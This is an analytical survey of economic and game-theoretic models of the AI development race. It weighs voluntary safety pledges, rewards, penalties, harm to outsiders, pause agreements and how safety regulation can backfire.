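A larger budget for penalties doesn't make signing more attractive, because penalties don't increase honest signers' payoffs and don't apply to those who refuse to sign. In simulations with 100 players, rewards produced more cooperation than penalties in most cases. Penalties did better only when both the budget and the joining cost were low, for example a budget of 0.5 and a joining cost below about 0.5.

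Spending part of the budget on paying players to sign often raised cooperation further, although it left less for compliance. With a budget of 2, it helped at every joining cost that Han examined, but with a budget of 1 it helped only when the joining cost was fairly high. The best share to spend on signing rose with the joining cost. The gain was greater with penalties than with rewards, since rewards for compliance already attract signers. If too much of the budget went to signing, players took the payment, signed and then defected.

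The comparison favours rewards partly because it gives both methods the same budget per player. Han notes that rewards may become more expensive when most players comply, since the institution has to keep paying all of them. Penalties cost little once nobody cheats. *First carrot, then stick*, a study of incentives for cooperation, points out that rewarding many cooperators or penalising many defectors either costs a great deal or spreads a fixed budget too thinly. Its remedy is to reward cooperation while cooperation is rare and punish defection once defection is rare.

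Applied to the race, payments for signing can do harm that they cannot do in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation is always better for the group. Suppose an institution pays each signer $g$ per round when a pledge is in force. Signing then spreads when

$$51 - \epsilon + g > 77(1 - p_r).$$

A payment equal to the signing cost brings the threshold back to 0.34, the risk above which safe development is in the racers' own interest. When signing is free, a payment of 10 lowers the threshold to 0.21. The subsidy then causes over-regulation again, because developers would sign in races with a risk between 0.21 and 0.34, where unsafe development would earn them more from the race itself.

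A small payment for signing, made whether or not the rival signs, is more useful because it gives the first signer in an unsafe population an advantage it otherwise lacks. At a disaster risk of 0.6, with free signing and an intensity of selection of 1, a payment of 1 per round raises a single signer's chance of converting the whole population from 26 per cent to about 66 per cent. The threshold for signing falls only from 0.34 to 0.31.

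Two studies from 2025 narrow the case for rewards. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) applies the same budget split to two firms choosing between a more and a less profitable technology. The firms do best when they choose differently, so they can agree in advance to do so, with the firm that gets the better technology compensating the other. The abstract reports that rewards consistently achieve more coordination than punishments, but the detailed results are more mixed.

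When the better technology was only slightly more profitable, rewards outperformed punishments by up to 31 percentage points. When it was much more profitable, punishments usually did better, by up to about 7.5 points. The best split of the budget also changed. In the first case, punishments worked best with about 60 per cent of the budget spent on signing. In the second, spending on signing reduced coordination under rewards. An institution would have to know how much more profitable the better technology was before it could choose its incentive.

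In *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, Song and Han (2025) let players leave the game, even after signing a commitment, for a payoff between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation. This option made players slightly more willing to sign, but most of them then left instead of cooperating. They also compared a strict rule, which rewards only signers who cooperate, with a flexible rule, which rewards any signer who doesn't defect. The flexible rule attracted players who signed, collected the reward and left. The strict rule prevented this and produced more cooperation. The flexible rule gave higher total welfare when leaving had a high payoff and the budget was small, because it let players take the better alternative.

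Whoever runs a safety pledge that pays its signers would face a similar choice if signers could abandon a project after signing. Paying only for completed safe work would prevent developers from signing just for the money, while paying everyone who did nothing unsafe would also reward developers who gave up projects that were not worth finishing.

### The arrangements side by side

The table sets out the long-run outcome for a short race between two developers with a speed advantage of 1.5.

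| | Innovation zone | Dilemma zone | Compliance zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Unsafe, which earns the racers more | Unsafe, which earns the racers less | Safe |
| Uniform penalty | Mostly safe if the penalty is strong and cheap to impose, which is over-regulation | Safe with the same penalty; often unsafe if punishing costs the punisher as much speed as it takes away | Safe |
| Reward from a rival | Unsafe, as with no rule | Safer if the reward adds more speed than it costs, mainly at higher risks | Safe |
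| Pledge with a peer penalty | Unsafe, because developers decline to sign | Safe if the punisher can still outrun the cheater; otherwise cheating persists | Safe |
| Pledge with an institutional penalty | Unsafe, because developers decline to sign | Safe if the cut exceeds the speed gained by cheating; partly safe if it falls short | Safe |

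## Whether over-regulation survives a fuller count of harms and benefits

Han and colleagues call an outcome "collectively preferred" when it gives the racers a higher average payoff. By that measure, they warn, a misplaced regulation would destroy the welfare gained in the innovation zone, which extends to a disaster risk of 33 per cent at a speed advantage of 1.5. Whether a rule is misplaced also depends on how much disasters harm people outside the race and how much successes benefit them.

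### Harm to outsiders

*To regulate or not* acknowledges that a disaster may affect society as a whole, but its extended model covers only damage to rival developers. When an unsafe developer has a disaster, a safe rival loses a fraction of its own payoff. Han and colleagues find that this does not move the payoff boundary. This is because the boundary compares an all-safe population with an all-unsafe one, and safe developers never race unsafe ones in either. The imitation boundary barely moves either, since a safe developer who is losing the race has only 0.6 per round to lose.

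The extension also omits the damage that unsafe developers do to each other. If a disaster caused by either one wiped out both developers' winnings, each would keep its winnings with probability $(1-p_r)^2$, and the payoff boundary would fall from 33 to 18 per cent.

Han and colleagues do not model harm to people outside the race, but their payoffs need only one more term to include it. Suppose that each disaster costs outsiders $h$ times a racer's share of the prize. Unsafe development then gives the higher total, for racers and outsiders together, when

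$$s\,(1 - p_r - h\,p_r) > 1, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p_r < \frac{1 - 1/s}{1 + h}.$$

At a speed advantage of 1.5, the boundary falls to 17 per cent if outsiders lose as much as the racer's share ($h = 1$), and to 3 per cent if they lose ten times as much ($h = 10$).

The imitation boundary stays at 78 per cent, because developers copy whoever earns most and outsiders' losses do not reduce developers' earnings. With $h = 10$, the dilemma zone therefore runs from 3 to 78 per cent, and over-regulation is possible only in a narrow range of risks. The peer sanction that takes little from the developer imposing it previously over-regulated at risks from about 4 per cent up to the payoff boundary, but now produces the better outcome throughout that range.

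Outsiders also gain from technology that works. If each success gives them $g$ times the racer's share of the prize, $h$ becomes $h/(1+g)$ in the same calculation. With $h = 10$ and $g = 4$, the boundary is 11 per cent. It approaches 33 per cent as $g$ grows but never exceeds it, because unsafe development speeds up outsiders' benefit by the same factor as the racers' prize.

The Windfall Clause, which Han and colleagues mention, would not change any of these boundaries if it shared a fixed fraction of every prize with society. It would move part of the prize from racers to outsiders without changing the total, and would reduce the rewards of safe and unsafe winners by the same proportion.

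Nobody has measured $h$ or $g$ for an AI project, and both must differ greatly between products. A faulty tool for writing advertisements may do little harm to anyone but its maker. A system that helped someone build a biological weapon could do harm many times greater than any prize its developer hoped to win.

### What finishing sooner is worth

The original boundary also assumes that finishing 1.5 times as fast makes a prize worth 1.5 times as much, which suits only repeated races.

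For a prize that comes only once, the usual way to value speed is to discount later income. Let $r$ be the yearly discount rate and $T$ the number of years that safe development takes. Two unsafe developers then do better than two safe ones when

$$\frac{1 - p_r}{(1+r)^{T/s}} > \frac{1}{(1+r)^{T}}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p_r < 1 - (1+r)^{-(T - T/s)}.$$

If skipping precautions brings the prize in two years instead of three and the discount rate is 5 per cent a year, the developers should accept a disaster risk of no more than about 5 per cent. Justifying the model's 33 per cent would require a discount rate of 50 per cent.

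Many fields offer more than one prize but not an endless supply. The table extends the calculation to a field with several successive prizes, each of which takes three years to reach safely or two years unsafely. It gives the highest disaster risk at which unsafe development is still better, again at a discount rate of 5 per cent.

| Prizes in the field | No harm to outsiders | $h = 1$ | $h = 10$ |
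|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 20% | 10% | 1.8% |
| No limit | 35% | 17% | 3.2% |

The last row is close to the model's own result. That row assumes that a developer loses only one prize in a disaster and can enter the next race as usual. If a disaster put the developer out of business for good, the limit would be 4.8 per cent however many prizes lay ahead, because each race would also put all the later prizes at risk.

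### How much catastrophic risk growth can justify

Economists have studied the related question of how much extinction risk society should accept for faster growth. In the first model in Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year, and each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about six times a person's yearly consumption. In the model, the AI is worth running until that value reaches ten times consumption, because ten is the ratio of the growth rate to the risk.

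How soon this happens depends on risk aversion, which here means how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same well-being, society should run the AI for 40 years, which would make it 55 times richer with a total extinction risk of about one in three. With a risk aversion of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when it would be 57 per cent richer and have accepted a 4 per cent risk. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent instead of 1, it should not run the AI at all in either case.

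Jones's second model has a single risk when AI is adopted. With a risk aversion of 2, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9 per cent if AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year, and only 7.1 per cent even if it delivers infinite consumption at once. If AI also halved the death rate, the limit would rise to 29 per cent, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does.

The race model has no such diminishing returns, so a prize twice as large counts exactly twice as much. That is a fair description of a company whose shareholders spread their money over many firms, but a poor one of people who could lose their lives or livelihoods in a disaster. Applying the racers' attitude to risk to the public therefore overstates how much risk the public should accept.

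Growiec and Prettner (2025, *The Economics of p(doom)*) reach much lower limits on acceptable risk than Jones. They assume that AI raises growth to 30 per cent a year, that the discount rate is 3 per cent, and that an AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone immediately. The highest acceptable probability of that outcome is then 45 per cent with logarithmic utility, 0.28 per cent with a risk aversion of 1.5, and about 0.001 per cent with a risk aversion of 2.

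The last two figures depend heavily on how consumption is measured. They are consistent with starting consumption of about 47,000 times the subsistence level, with utility set to zero at subsistence. With a risk aversion of 2, this makes a year of life worth roughly 47,000 years of consumption, compared with Jones's six. Jones's figure comes from estimates of what people pay to reduce their risk of dying, so limits of a few per cent are better supported than limits of a thousandth of one per cent.

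Growiec and Prettner also observe that a few political leaders or company heads will probably decide whether to deploy such an AI, and that they may be much less averse to the risk than the public. This matters for a voluntary pledge, because the same people would decide whether to sign it.

### Where the original boundary fits

Both papers concern AI that could transform the economy or kill everyone, but the race model is also meant to cover narrow fields. For a narrow product whose failure harms only its maker, $h$ is close to zero. If the maker can also start on the next product immediately, the original boundary of 33 per cent may be about right. A company testing unusual designs for warehouse software could reasonably accept a one-in-four chance of losing its investment, and regulation that forced it to work more slowly would leave it worse off without protecting anyone.

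Delay can also lead to more deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and compares building AI far more capable than humans to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Under these assumptions, launching it immediately increases their life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent.

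That figure compares launching now with never launching, but developers in the race model choose between a dangerous product now and a safe one later. On Bostrom's assumptions, about 2.5 per cent of the people now alive would die during a one-year wait for a risk-free launch and so lose their chance of a much longer life. An immediate launch would therefore be better only if its risk were below about 2.4 per cent. The actual death rate is lower, at a little under 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year, which would bring the limit below 1 per cent. Even when the deaths caused by delay count in full, launching a year earlier does not justify a risk anywhere near 33 per cent.

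In Bostrom's models of timing, which include gradual progress in safety, launching at once is best when the initial risk is low, and waiting for at most a few years is usually best when it is higher. Jones leaves out the option of waiting but notes that it may be best to delay until the risk can be reduced. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds pauses to Jones's model. After an August 2025 correction to the extension's code, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

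Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* counts only the interests of people alive today. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that this leaves out future generations and what people actually want, and that Bostrom never mentions the consent of those put at risk. Häggström would require a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone built superintelligence. Bostrom replied to such criticism in an online discussion of the paper, saying that counting only existing people is not necessarily correct but may be part of a more plausible view. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* defends a focus on the near term by arguing that effects in the far future are too uncertain to justify large sacrifices now.

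The objection about consent applies to the race model even if one ignores future generations, because a safety pledge requires the agreement of the developers, who collect the prize, but not of the outsiders who would share the harm.

### Whether safety costs speed

All these calculations assume that precautions slow developers down. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that policymakers exaggerate this slowdown. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. The idea depends on three assumptions, all of which Abiri disputes: that a technological lead lasts, that rules slow innovation, and that racing ahead makes a country more secure.

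Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. If rivals can erase a lead within months, the prize $B$ in the race model is small, and developers have less incentive to cut corners.

Evidence that rules need not slow innovation comes from companies, which report that well-designed governance streamlines their work, and from environmental regulation. Abiri cites a 1995 argument by Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde that well-designed environmental rules can prompt innovations that repay some or all of the rules' cost. A later review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness.

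If precautions take little time, the speed advantage $s$ is close to 1. At $s = 1.1$, the payoff boundary falls from 33 to 9 per cent, even without harm to outsiders, so a strict rule would rarely over-regulate. Unsafe play would still spread by imitation up to a risk of 70 per cent, because a developer who is only slightly faster still takes the whole prize. Abiri's argument therefore weakens the worry about over-regulation, but a rule is still needed.

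Many politicians and companies disagree. Senator Ted Cruz has said that the way to beat China is to out-innovate it rather than burden developers with European-style regulations, and Vice President JD Vance has warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it takes off. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries who do not share its values. Han and colleagues raise the less political concern that heavy regulation is harder on start-ups than on large companies and may leave a few large companies in control of the market.

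The evidence from environmental rules does not establish how much safety work delays an AI developer. Rules could have little effect on an industry's competitiveness and still delay a developer by several months, which may decide who wins a close race. The benefits of clear rules also come from rules that bind everyone, whereas a developer in the race model who takes precautions alone falls behind.

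Abiri has a stronger case on security, where the argument concerns harm to outsiders. Abiri expects deregulation to spread AI-generated disinformation in the near term, make biological weapons easier to build in the medium term, and encourage countries to deploy AI systems that nobody can control in the long term. If any of these dangers is serious, $h$ is large, and even a big speed advantage justifies only a small risk.

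### Which part of the case for pledges remains

Letting developers decline the pledge is a strength only if outsiders lose little. Developers sign only when the risk of disaster is above about 34 per cent, whatever happens to outsiders. With $h = 1$, developers at risks between 17 and 34 per cent decline a pledge that would make racers and outsiders together better off. With $h = 10$, that range starts at 3 per cent.

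At a risk of 0.2, unsafe developers earn 61.6 each per round and safe ones earn 51. If the harm to outsiders equals a racer's share of the prize, outsiders lose 15 per round for each unsafe developer, which lowers the total per unsafe developer to 46.6. If outsiders lose ten times as much, the total is about −88. A strong uniform penalty would keep all developers safe and earning 51 each, so the outcome that Han's group calls over-regulation becomes the better one in both cases.

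At higher risks, the pledge is still beneficial when the count includes more than the racers' winnings. Above a 34 per cent risk, safety is better for both racers and outsiders, so counting any harm to outsiders makes the pledge more valuable.

The pledge replaces a regulator's knowledge of the disaster risk with developers' earnings, but those earnings contain no information about $h$. If unsafe development is wrongly restrained, each racer loses at most 26 per round, the loss when the risk is zero, and outsiders may lose by waiting longer for the technology. The loss from wrongly allowing it has no such limit, because the harm to outsiders can be many times the prize.

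One remedy would be to make developers pay for the harm they cause. But in the race model, a disaster already takes all of a developer's winnings, leaving nothing from the race to compensate anyone. Compulsory insurance would avoid this problem by collecting the money beforehand. At a risk of 0.2 and with $h = 1$, a fair premium would be 15 per round. An unsafe non-signer would then keep 46.6 and do better by signing. The threshold for signing would fall from 34 to 17 per cent, the level at which safety is better for racers and outsiders together. The insurer would need to estimate the disaster risk to set the premium, though, and the pledge was supposed to make such an estimate unnecessary.

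## What other race models say about rules and agreements

In Han and colleagues' evolutionary race model, a disaster ruins only the unsafe developer who caused it. In some economists' models, one disaster ruins every competitor, so each has a selfish reason to want its rivals to be careful. Other models change who must obey a safety rule or how long a cheater can go unnoticed.

### Two firms facing one disaster

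Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause (speed 0) to full speed (speed 1). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutional preparedness, rises at a constant speed $g$ between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the frontier, the capability of the more capable firm, stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard is the chance of a disaster per unit of time.

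Until then, a firm with capability $A_i$ whose rival has capability $A_j$ earns profit at the rate $e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}$, where $\alpha > \beta > 0$. A firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's, and equal progress raises both firms' profits. Development has no direct cost.

The firms can race at full speed, or they can pace, which means rising together with the threshold. The comparison is simplest when the hazard above the threshold is a constant $\lambda$. With a discount rate $r$, the value of each course to a firm that starts level with its rival on the threshold, as a multiple of its current yearly profit, is

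$$\text{pacing: } \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha - \beta)}, \qquad \text{racing: } \frac{1}{r - (\alpha - \beta) + \lambda}.$$

Pacing is worth more to both firms when $\lambda > (1-g)(\alpha - \beta)$, but a firm won't necessarily slow down alone. Suppose its rival will race regardless. If the firm is slightly ahead, it controls the frontier for the moment and can avoid the hazard by slowing to the threshold's speed, but it gives up profit growth of $(1-g)\alpha$ while it does. It therefore gains by slowing only if $\lambda > (1-g)\alpha$, a stricter condition.

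These two levels separate Fudenberg and Koh's three regions. Below the lower level, only racing is an equilibrium. Between the two levels, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above the upper level, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. The table gives an example in which a firm's profit rises by 30 per cent a year from its own full-speed development and falls by 20 per cent a year from its rival's, the threshold rises at half of full speed, and the discount rate is 15 per cent.

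| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 10 | 11.1 | Racing only |
| 0.06 | 10 | 9.1 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.10 | 10 | 6.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.16 | 10 | 4.8 | Pacing only |

In this model, the lower boundary is a hazard of 0.05 a year and the upper boundary is 0.15. At a hazard of 0.04, a rule that forced both firms to pace would reduce each firm's value by about a tenth, so over-regulation is possible here too.

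In the middle region, the firms can keep each other pacing without a regulator. Each paces as long as the other does, and if either speeds up, both race from then on. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, for hazards up to the upper level, this threat can sustain pacing exactly when both firms prefer pacing to racing. In the evolutionary model, the pledge spreads on nearly the same condition, but it needs a penalty for cheaters because retaliation is too weak in a short race. Fudenberg and Koh's firms earn profits continuously, so a cheater bears the consequences of the race for a long time.

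A leading firm's choice still depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. In one example, a firm slightly ahead earns 0.345 times its initial profit rate by racing at once. If it slows until its rival catches up and the rival then races on, it earns 0.340. If both firms pace after the rival catches up, the same formulas give 0.370.

Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster, the hazard is higher, or firms are more patient. If the threshold in the example rose at 0.8 of full speed, the boundaries would fall from 0.05 and 0.15 to 0.02 and 0.06. Pacing is harder to begin once firms are far above the threshold. In the model, they keep racing because their existing systems would remain dangerous during a pause and they would lose growth while waiting for safety to catch up.

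### Hidden capabilities

These results assume that each firm always sees how capable the other is. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm deploys each model after a fixed lag $L$, that the model stays hidden until then, and that only deployed models earn profits or create risk. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces builds up a lead of $(1-g)L$ before the rival notices. It keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

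The longest lag at which pacing can survive depends on how much the firms prefer pacing. In the example above, it is about one year at a hazard of 0.06 and nearly six years at 0.10. These lags are long because profits in the example respond slowly to capability. If profits, discounting and disasters all moved ten times as fast, the one-year limit would shrink to about five weeks. Below the lower boundary, pacing fails at any lag, and above the upper one it can hold at every lag. But when capabilities are hidden, mutual racing is also an equilibrium at every hazard, though Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker test of equilibrium in this case.

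In one race model, firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example to an outside evaluator working inside the company. Secrecy can prevent these firms from agreeing at all, whereas in the evolutionary model a hidden breach lets one cheater win one race.

Fudenberg and Koh's earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026) also has two firms and a common disaster, but a firm that stops can never restart. When the risk is high relative to profits, each firm would rather stop if and only if its rival stops. If the firms can monitor each other only imperfectly, the result is a war of attrition, in which each keeps racing in the hope that the other will stop first. A firm that has stopped also cannot deter its rival from racing by threatening to restart. An agreement to pause may therefore be easier to sustain if the firms can reverse the pause.

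### When restraint by one side does not make it safer

The threat of a disaster that would harm every firm stops a firm from racing only if that firm can reduce the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down lowers the risk immediately. With many competitors, one firm dropping out may barely change the risk.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms competing to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

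When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. For example, suppose that the winner gains 100 if there is no disaster, that a disaster costs every firm 300 whether or not it raced, and that the chance of disaster is 30 per cent. Winning is then worth $70 - 90 = -20$ on average. With four equal firms in the race, each expects $70/4 - 90 = -72.5$. A firm that quits while the other three continue expects $-90$, so it stays in. If no firm raced, each would get zero.

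The expected loss from disaster, 90, is the same whether a firm stays in the race or quits, so it cancels out of the decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes this kind of cancellation and concludes that raising the risk of an existential catastrophe does not stop the race. A penalty that fell only on the firm that raced would not cancel out, so it can influence a firm's decision even when a much larger shared loss does not.

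In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, extra resources per firm, such as computing power, always bring AGI closer, but their effect on the risk reverses at the critical number of firms. According to UChicago Harris's (2026) account of the work, extra resources can make development safer when there are few firms, because each can then invest in both speed and safety. A limit on computing power could therefore make a small market more dangerous.

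In the same account, a firm can make the whole race safer by credibly committing to slower development, because its competitors should respond by slowing down too. In the evolutionary model, a developer who commits alone loses to an unsafe rival. The results differ partly because firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model can adjust how much they spend on speed and have less need to hurry when a competitor is slower. An always-unsafe developer in the evolutionary model cannot make that adjustment.

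Competition can also make firms too cautious. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), firms decide when to deploy an AI product whose safety is uncertain. The advantage of moving first can push them to deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But a firm may also wait to learn from its rivals' experiments, and then too few firms enter. A pledge that delayed deployment would help with the first problem but worsen the second.

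### Two states choosing whether to pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two states that could develop superintelligence. Each state either races or pauses. A pausing state takes maximum safety measures and progresses more slowly, but it can still win. A state that wins by racing loses control of its system with probability 0.15, and both states then suffer harm $C$. Payoffs are scaled so that winning safely is worth 1 and losing to a safe rival is worth $1 - W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage.

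Each state's chance of winning depends on its lead and on a parameter $\sigma$, which represents uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. A higher $\sigma$ makes the outcome depend less on the lead and on racing. For two equal states, each of which would win half the time if both made the same choice, Roussel and colleagues' formulas reduce to two conditions. With $B = 0.15/\sigma$, a state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when

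$$C > \frac{W}{0.15}\left(1 - e^{-B}\right)\frac{1}{2} - 1,$$

and it prefers to pause even against a racing rival when

$$C > \frac{0.85\,W}{0.15}\left(e^{B} - 1\right)\frac{1}{2} - 1.$$

| Equal states | Pausing pays if the rival pauses | Pausing pays even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all ($W = 1$), low uncertainty ($\sigma = 0.1$) | $C$ above 1.6 | $C$ above 8.9 |
| Smaller advantage ($W = 0.7$), low uncertainty ($\sigma = 0.1$) | $C$ above 0.8 | $C$ above 5.9 |
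| Winner takes all ($W = 1$), more uncertainty ($\sigma = 0.2$) | $C$ above 0.8 | $C$ above 2.2 |

In the first row, both states race if they consider loss of control less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Above 8.9 times, both pause without any agreement. In between, a race is stable, and so is a pause if each state trusts the other to keep it. An agreement to pause can therefore help most in this middle range, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

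The outcome changes when one state has a clear lead. Suppose $W = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice, and losing control is 2.5 times as bad as a safe victory is good. The leader then pauses even if its rival races, and the rival races even if the leader pauses, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to about 38 per cent. Roussel and colleagues call this world Subversion. A mutual pledge would not hold there without a further inducement for the weaker state.

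*IAEA Solution* (2022) finds conditions under which a leader induces laggards to stay out of the race by sharing some of its discoveries. This can work even when nobody can verify compliance, and under some conditions it works when paying the laggards does not. The evolutionary pledge offers no such inducement, so it too can fail when one developer is far ahead.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of the cost $C$ are rising, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. That evidence shows growing concern but does not establish that any government puts $C$ above 1.6 times the value of supremacy. They also acknowledge that the states in their model choose only once, whereas real states could revise a pause as the technology approached.

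### A safety floor that lowers safety

A rule can also fail because it binds the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety, or floor, for either or both. In the simplest version, safety is the product's only attribute, and customers pay for it. The developer brings safety to a level $\beta_0$ at a cost of $\beta_0^2$. The specialist then raises it to $\beta_1$ at a cost of $(\beta_1 - \beta_0)^2$, and the two share a revenue of $\beta_1$.

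Suppose first that the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 to the product's safety level, so the final level is 0.50 and each earns 0.1875. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach 0.49, slightly below the unregulated level. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 even if it receives a system with no safety work, so the developer does none and earns 0.245. The specialist does all the safety work and earns almost nothing, and the final product is slightly less safe than before.

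The table applies the same payoffs to other floors.

| Floor | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 on the specialist | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 on the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 on the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
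| 0.60 on the specialist | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.5 on the developer, 1 on the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A safety floor for the specialist has no effect below 0.375, because the developer earns more by doing its share than by relying on the specialist to meet such a low standard. A floor between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, by almost a quarter in the worst case. A floor above 0.50 raises safety but leaves the specialist worse off.

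In Laufer and colleagues' own version of the example, the two companies first agree on the split that maximises their joint earnings. With a floor of 0.49, the developer gets about 88 per cent of the revenue. Each company adds 0.245 and the specialist earns nothing, but the final level is again 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor of this kind backfires whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. Simulations that add performance as a second quality also show that floors just below the unregulated level backfire.

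In the last row of the table, floors on both companies double the final safety level and raise both companies' earnings. The companies could not have reached this outcome by a simple promise, because once the developer had brought safety to 0.5, the specialist could raise its earnings from 0.25 to about 0.31 by adding only 0.25 more safety. Laufer and colleagues describe the rule as a commitment device, and the companies should welcome it for the same reason that developers in the evolutionary model sign an enforceable pledge.

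The example does not directly apply to races, since the two companies are partners and there is no disaster. Customers also reward safety, which removes the usual reason to cut corners. But the partnership creates a problem that the evolutionary models leave out. If only the companies that deploy AI products sign a pledge, the companies that build the underlying systems could do less on safety.

### How long a pause can hold

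Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long a leading country and a follower six months behind would each have to react if the other secretly broke a pause. The follower advances through its own research and by absorbing the leader's discoveries. Absorption slows as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops. The numbers are illustrative, and the main inputs come from a published scenario.

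Even if both countries obey the pause, the follower's time to catch up shrinks, because computing power keeps doubling every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore runs faster.

Gan combines this with a game in which each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats and its rival does not respond in time, and 1.0 if both race. If the monitors catch a cheater in time, the other country restarts and the cheater gets 1.0. Cheating therefore gains a country nothing if it has at least a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time, since $0.32 \times 1.0 + 0.68 \times 3.2$ is about 2.5. Reaching that chance takes more monitoring when the monitors have less time. Each country will spend at most 1.5 on monitoring, because that is how much it gains from a pause over racing.

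| Months since the pause began | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost to each country of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, although neither country has cheated and the gap in capability has not changed. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling that cost prevents the pause from starting. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the limit falls to 10.9 months. Adding verified safety research to the agreement makes the pause more valuable to both countries and extends it to 25.5 months.

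In Gan's model, the leader has less time to react when the countries are closer together in the race. A follower six months behind but with the leader's computing power would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for an agreement at the original monitoring cost. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, a large gap can tempt the weaker state to race. Roussel and colleagues look at who is likely to win, while Gan looks at how long the leader has to react.

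The date also depends on what a successful breach achieves. In Gan's example, a follower that overtakes the paused leader still reaches the final milestone second, because the leader restarts with far more computing power. Cheating helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance for coercion. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium throughout, so the conditions in the table make an agreement possible but not certain.

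Gan's model also shows how a rule in one country can increase the danger elsewhere. A monthly ceiling on risk lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent, but raises the worldwide chance from 80 to 97 per cent when the follower races. The ceiling slows the leader late in the process, when systems are most dangerous, and the follower then catches up with weaker safety research. This result assumes that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If each programme instead stays dangerous until it is complete, the worldwide chance is about 99 per cent with or without the ceiling.

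### Who bears the disaster, what rivals see and who enforces

The models differ in what a disaster does, what competitors know about one another, and how promises are enforced. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's earlier model sets every team's payoff to zero, which puts it among the models where a disaster harms all competitors.

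| Model | Who bears the disaster | What rivals can see | What enforces restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary race with a pledge | The unsafe developer | Who has signed, and any breach after the first round | A rival or an outside institution cuts the cheater's speed |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Both firms | Each other's capability, at once or after a lag | The threat of a return to racing |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Every firm, in the race or not | Commitments, if they are credible | A firm's own commitment, or public policy |
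| Roussel and colleagues | Both states | The size of the lead, but not the other's choice in advance | Nothing beyond each state's own interest |
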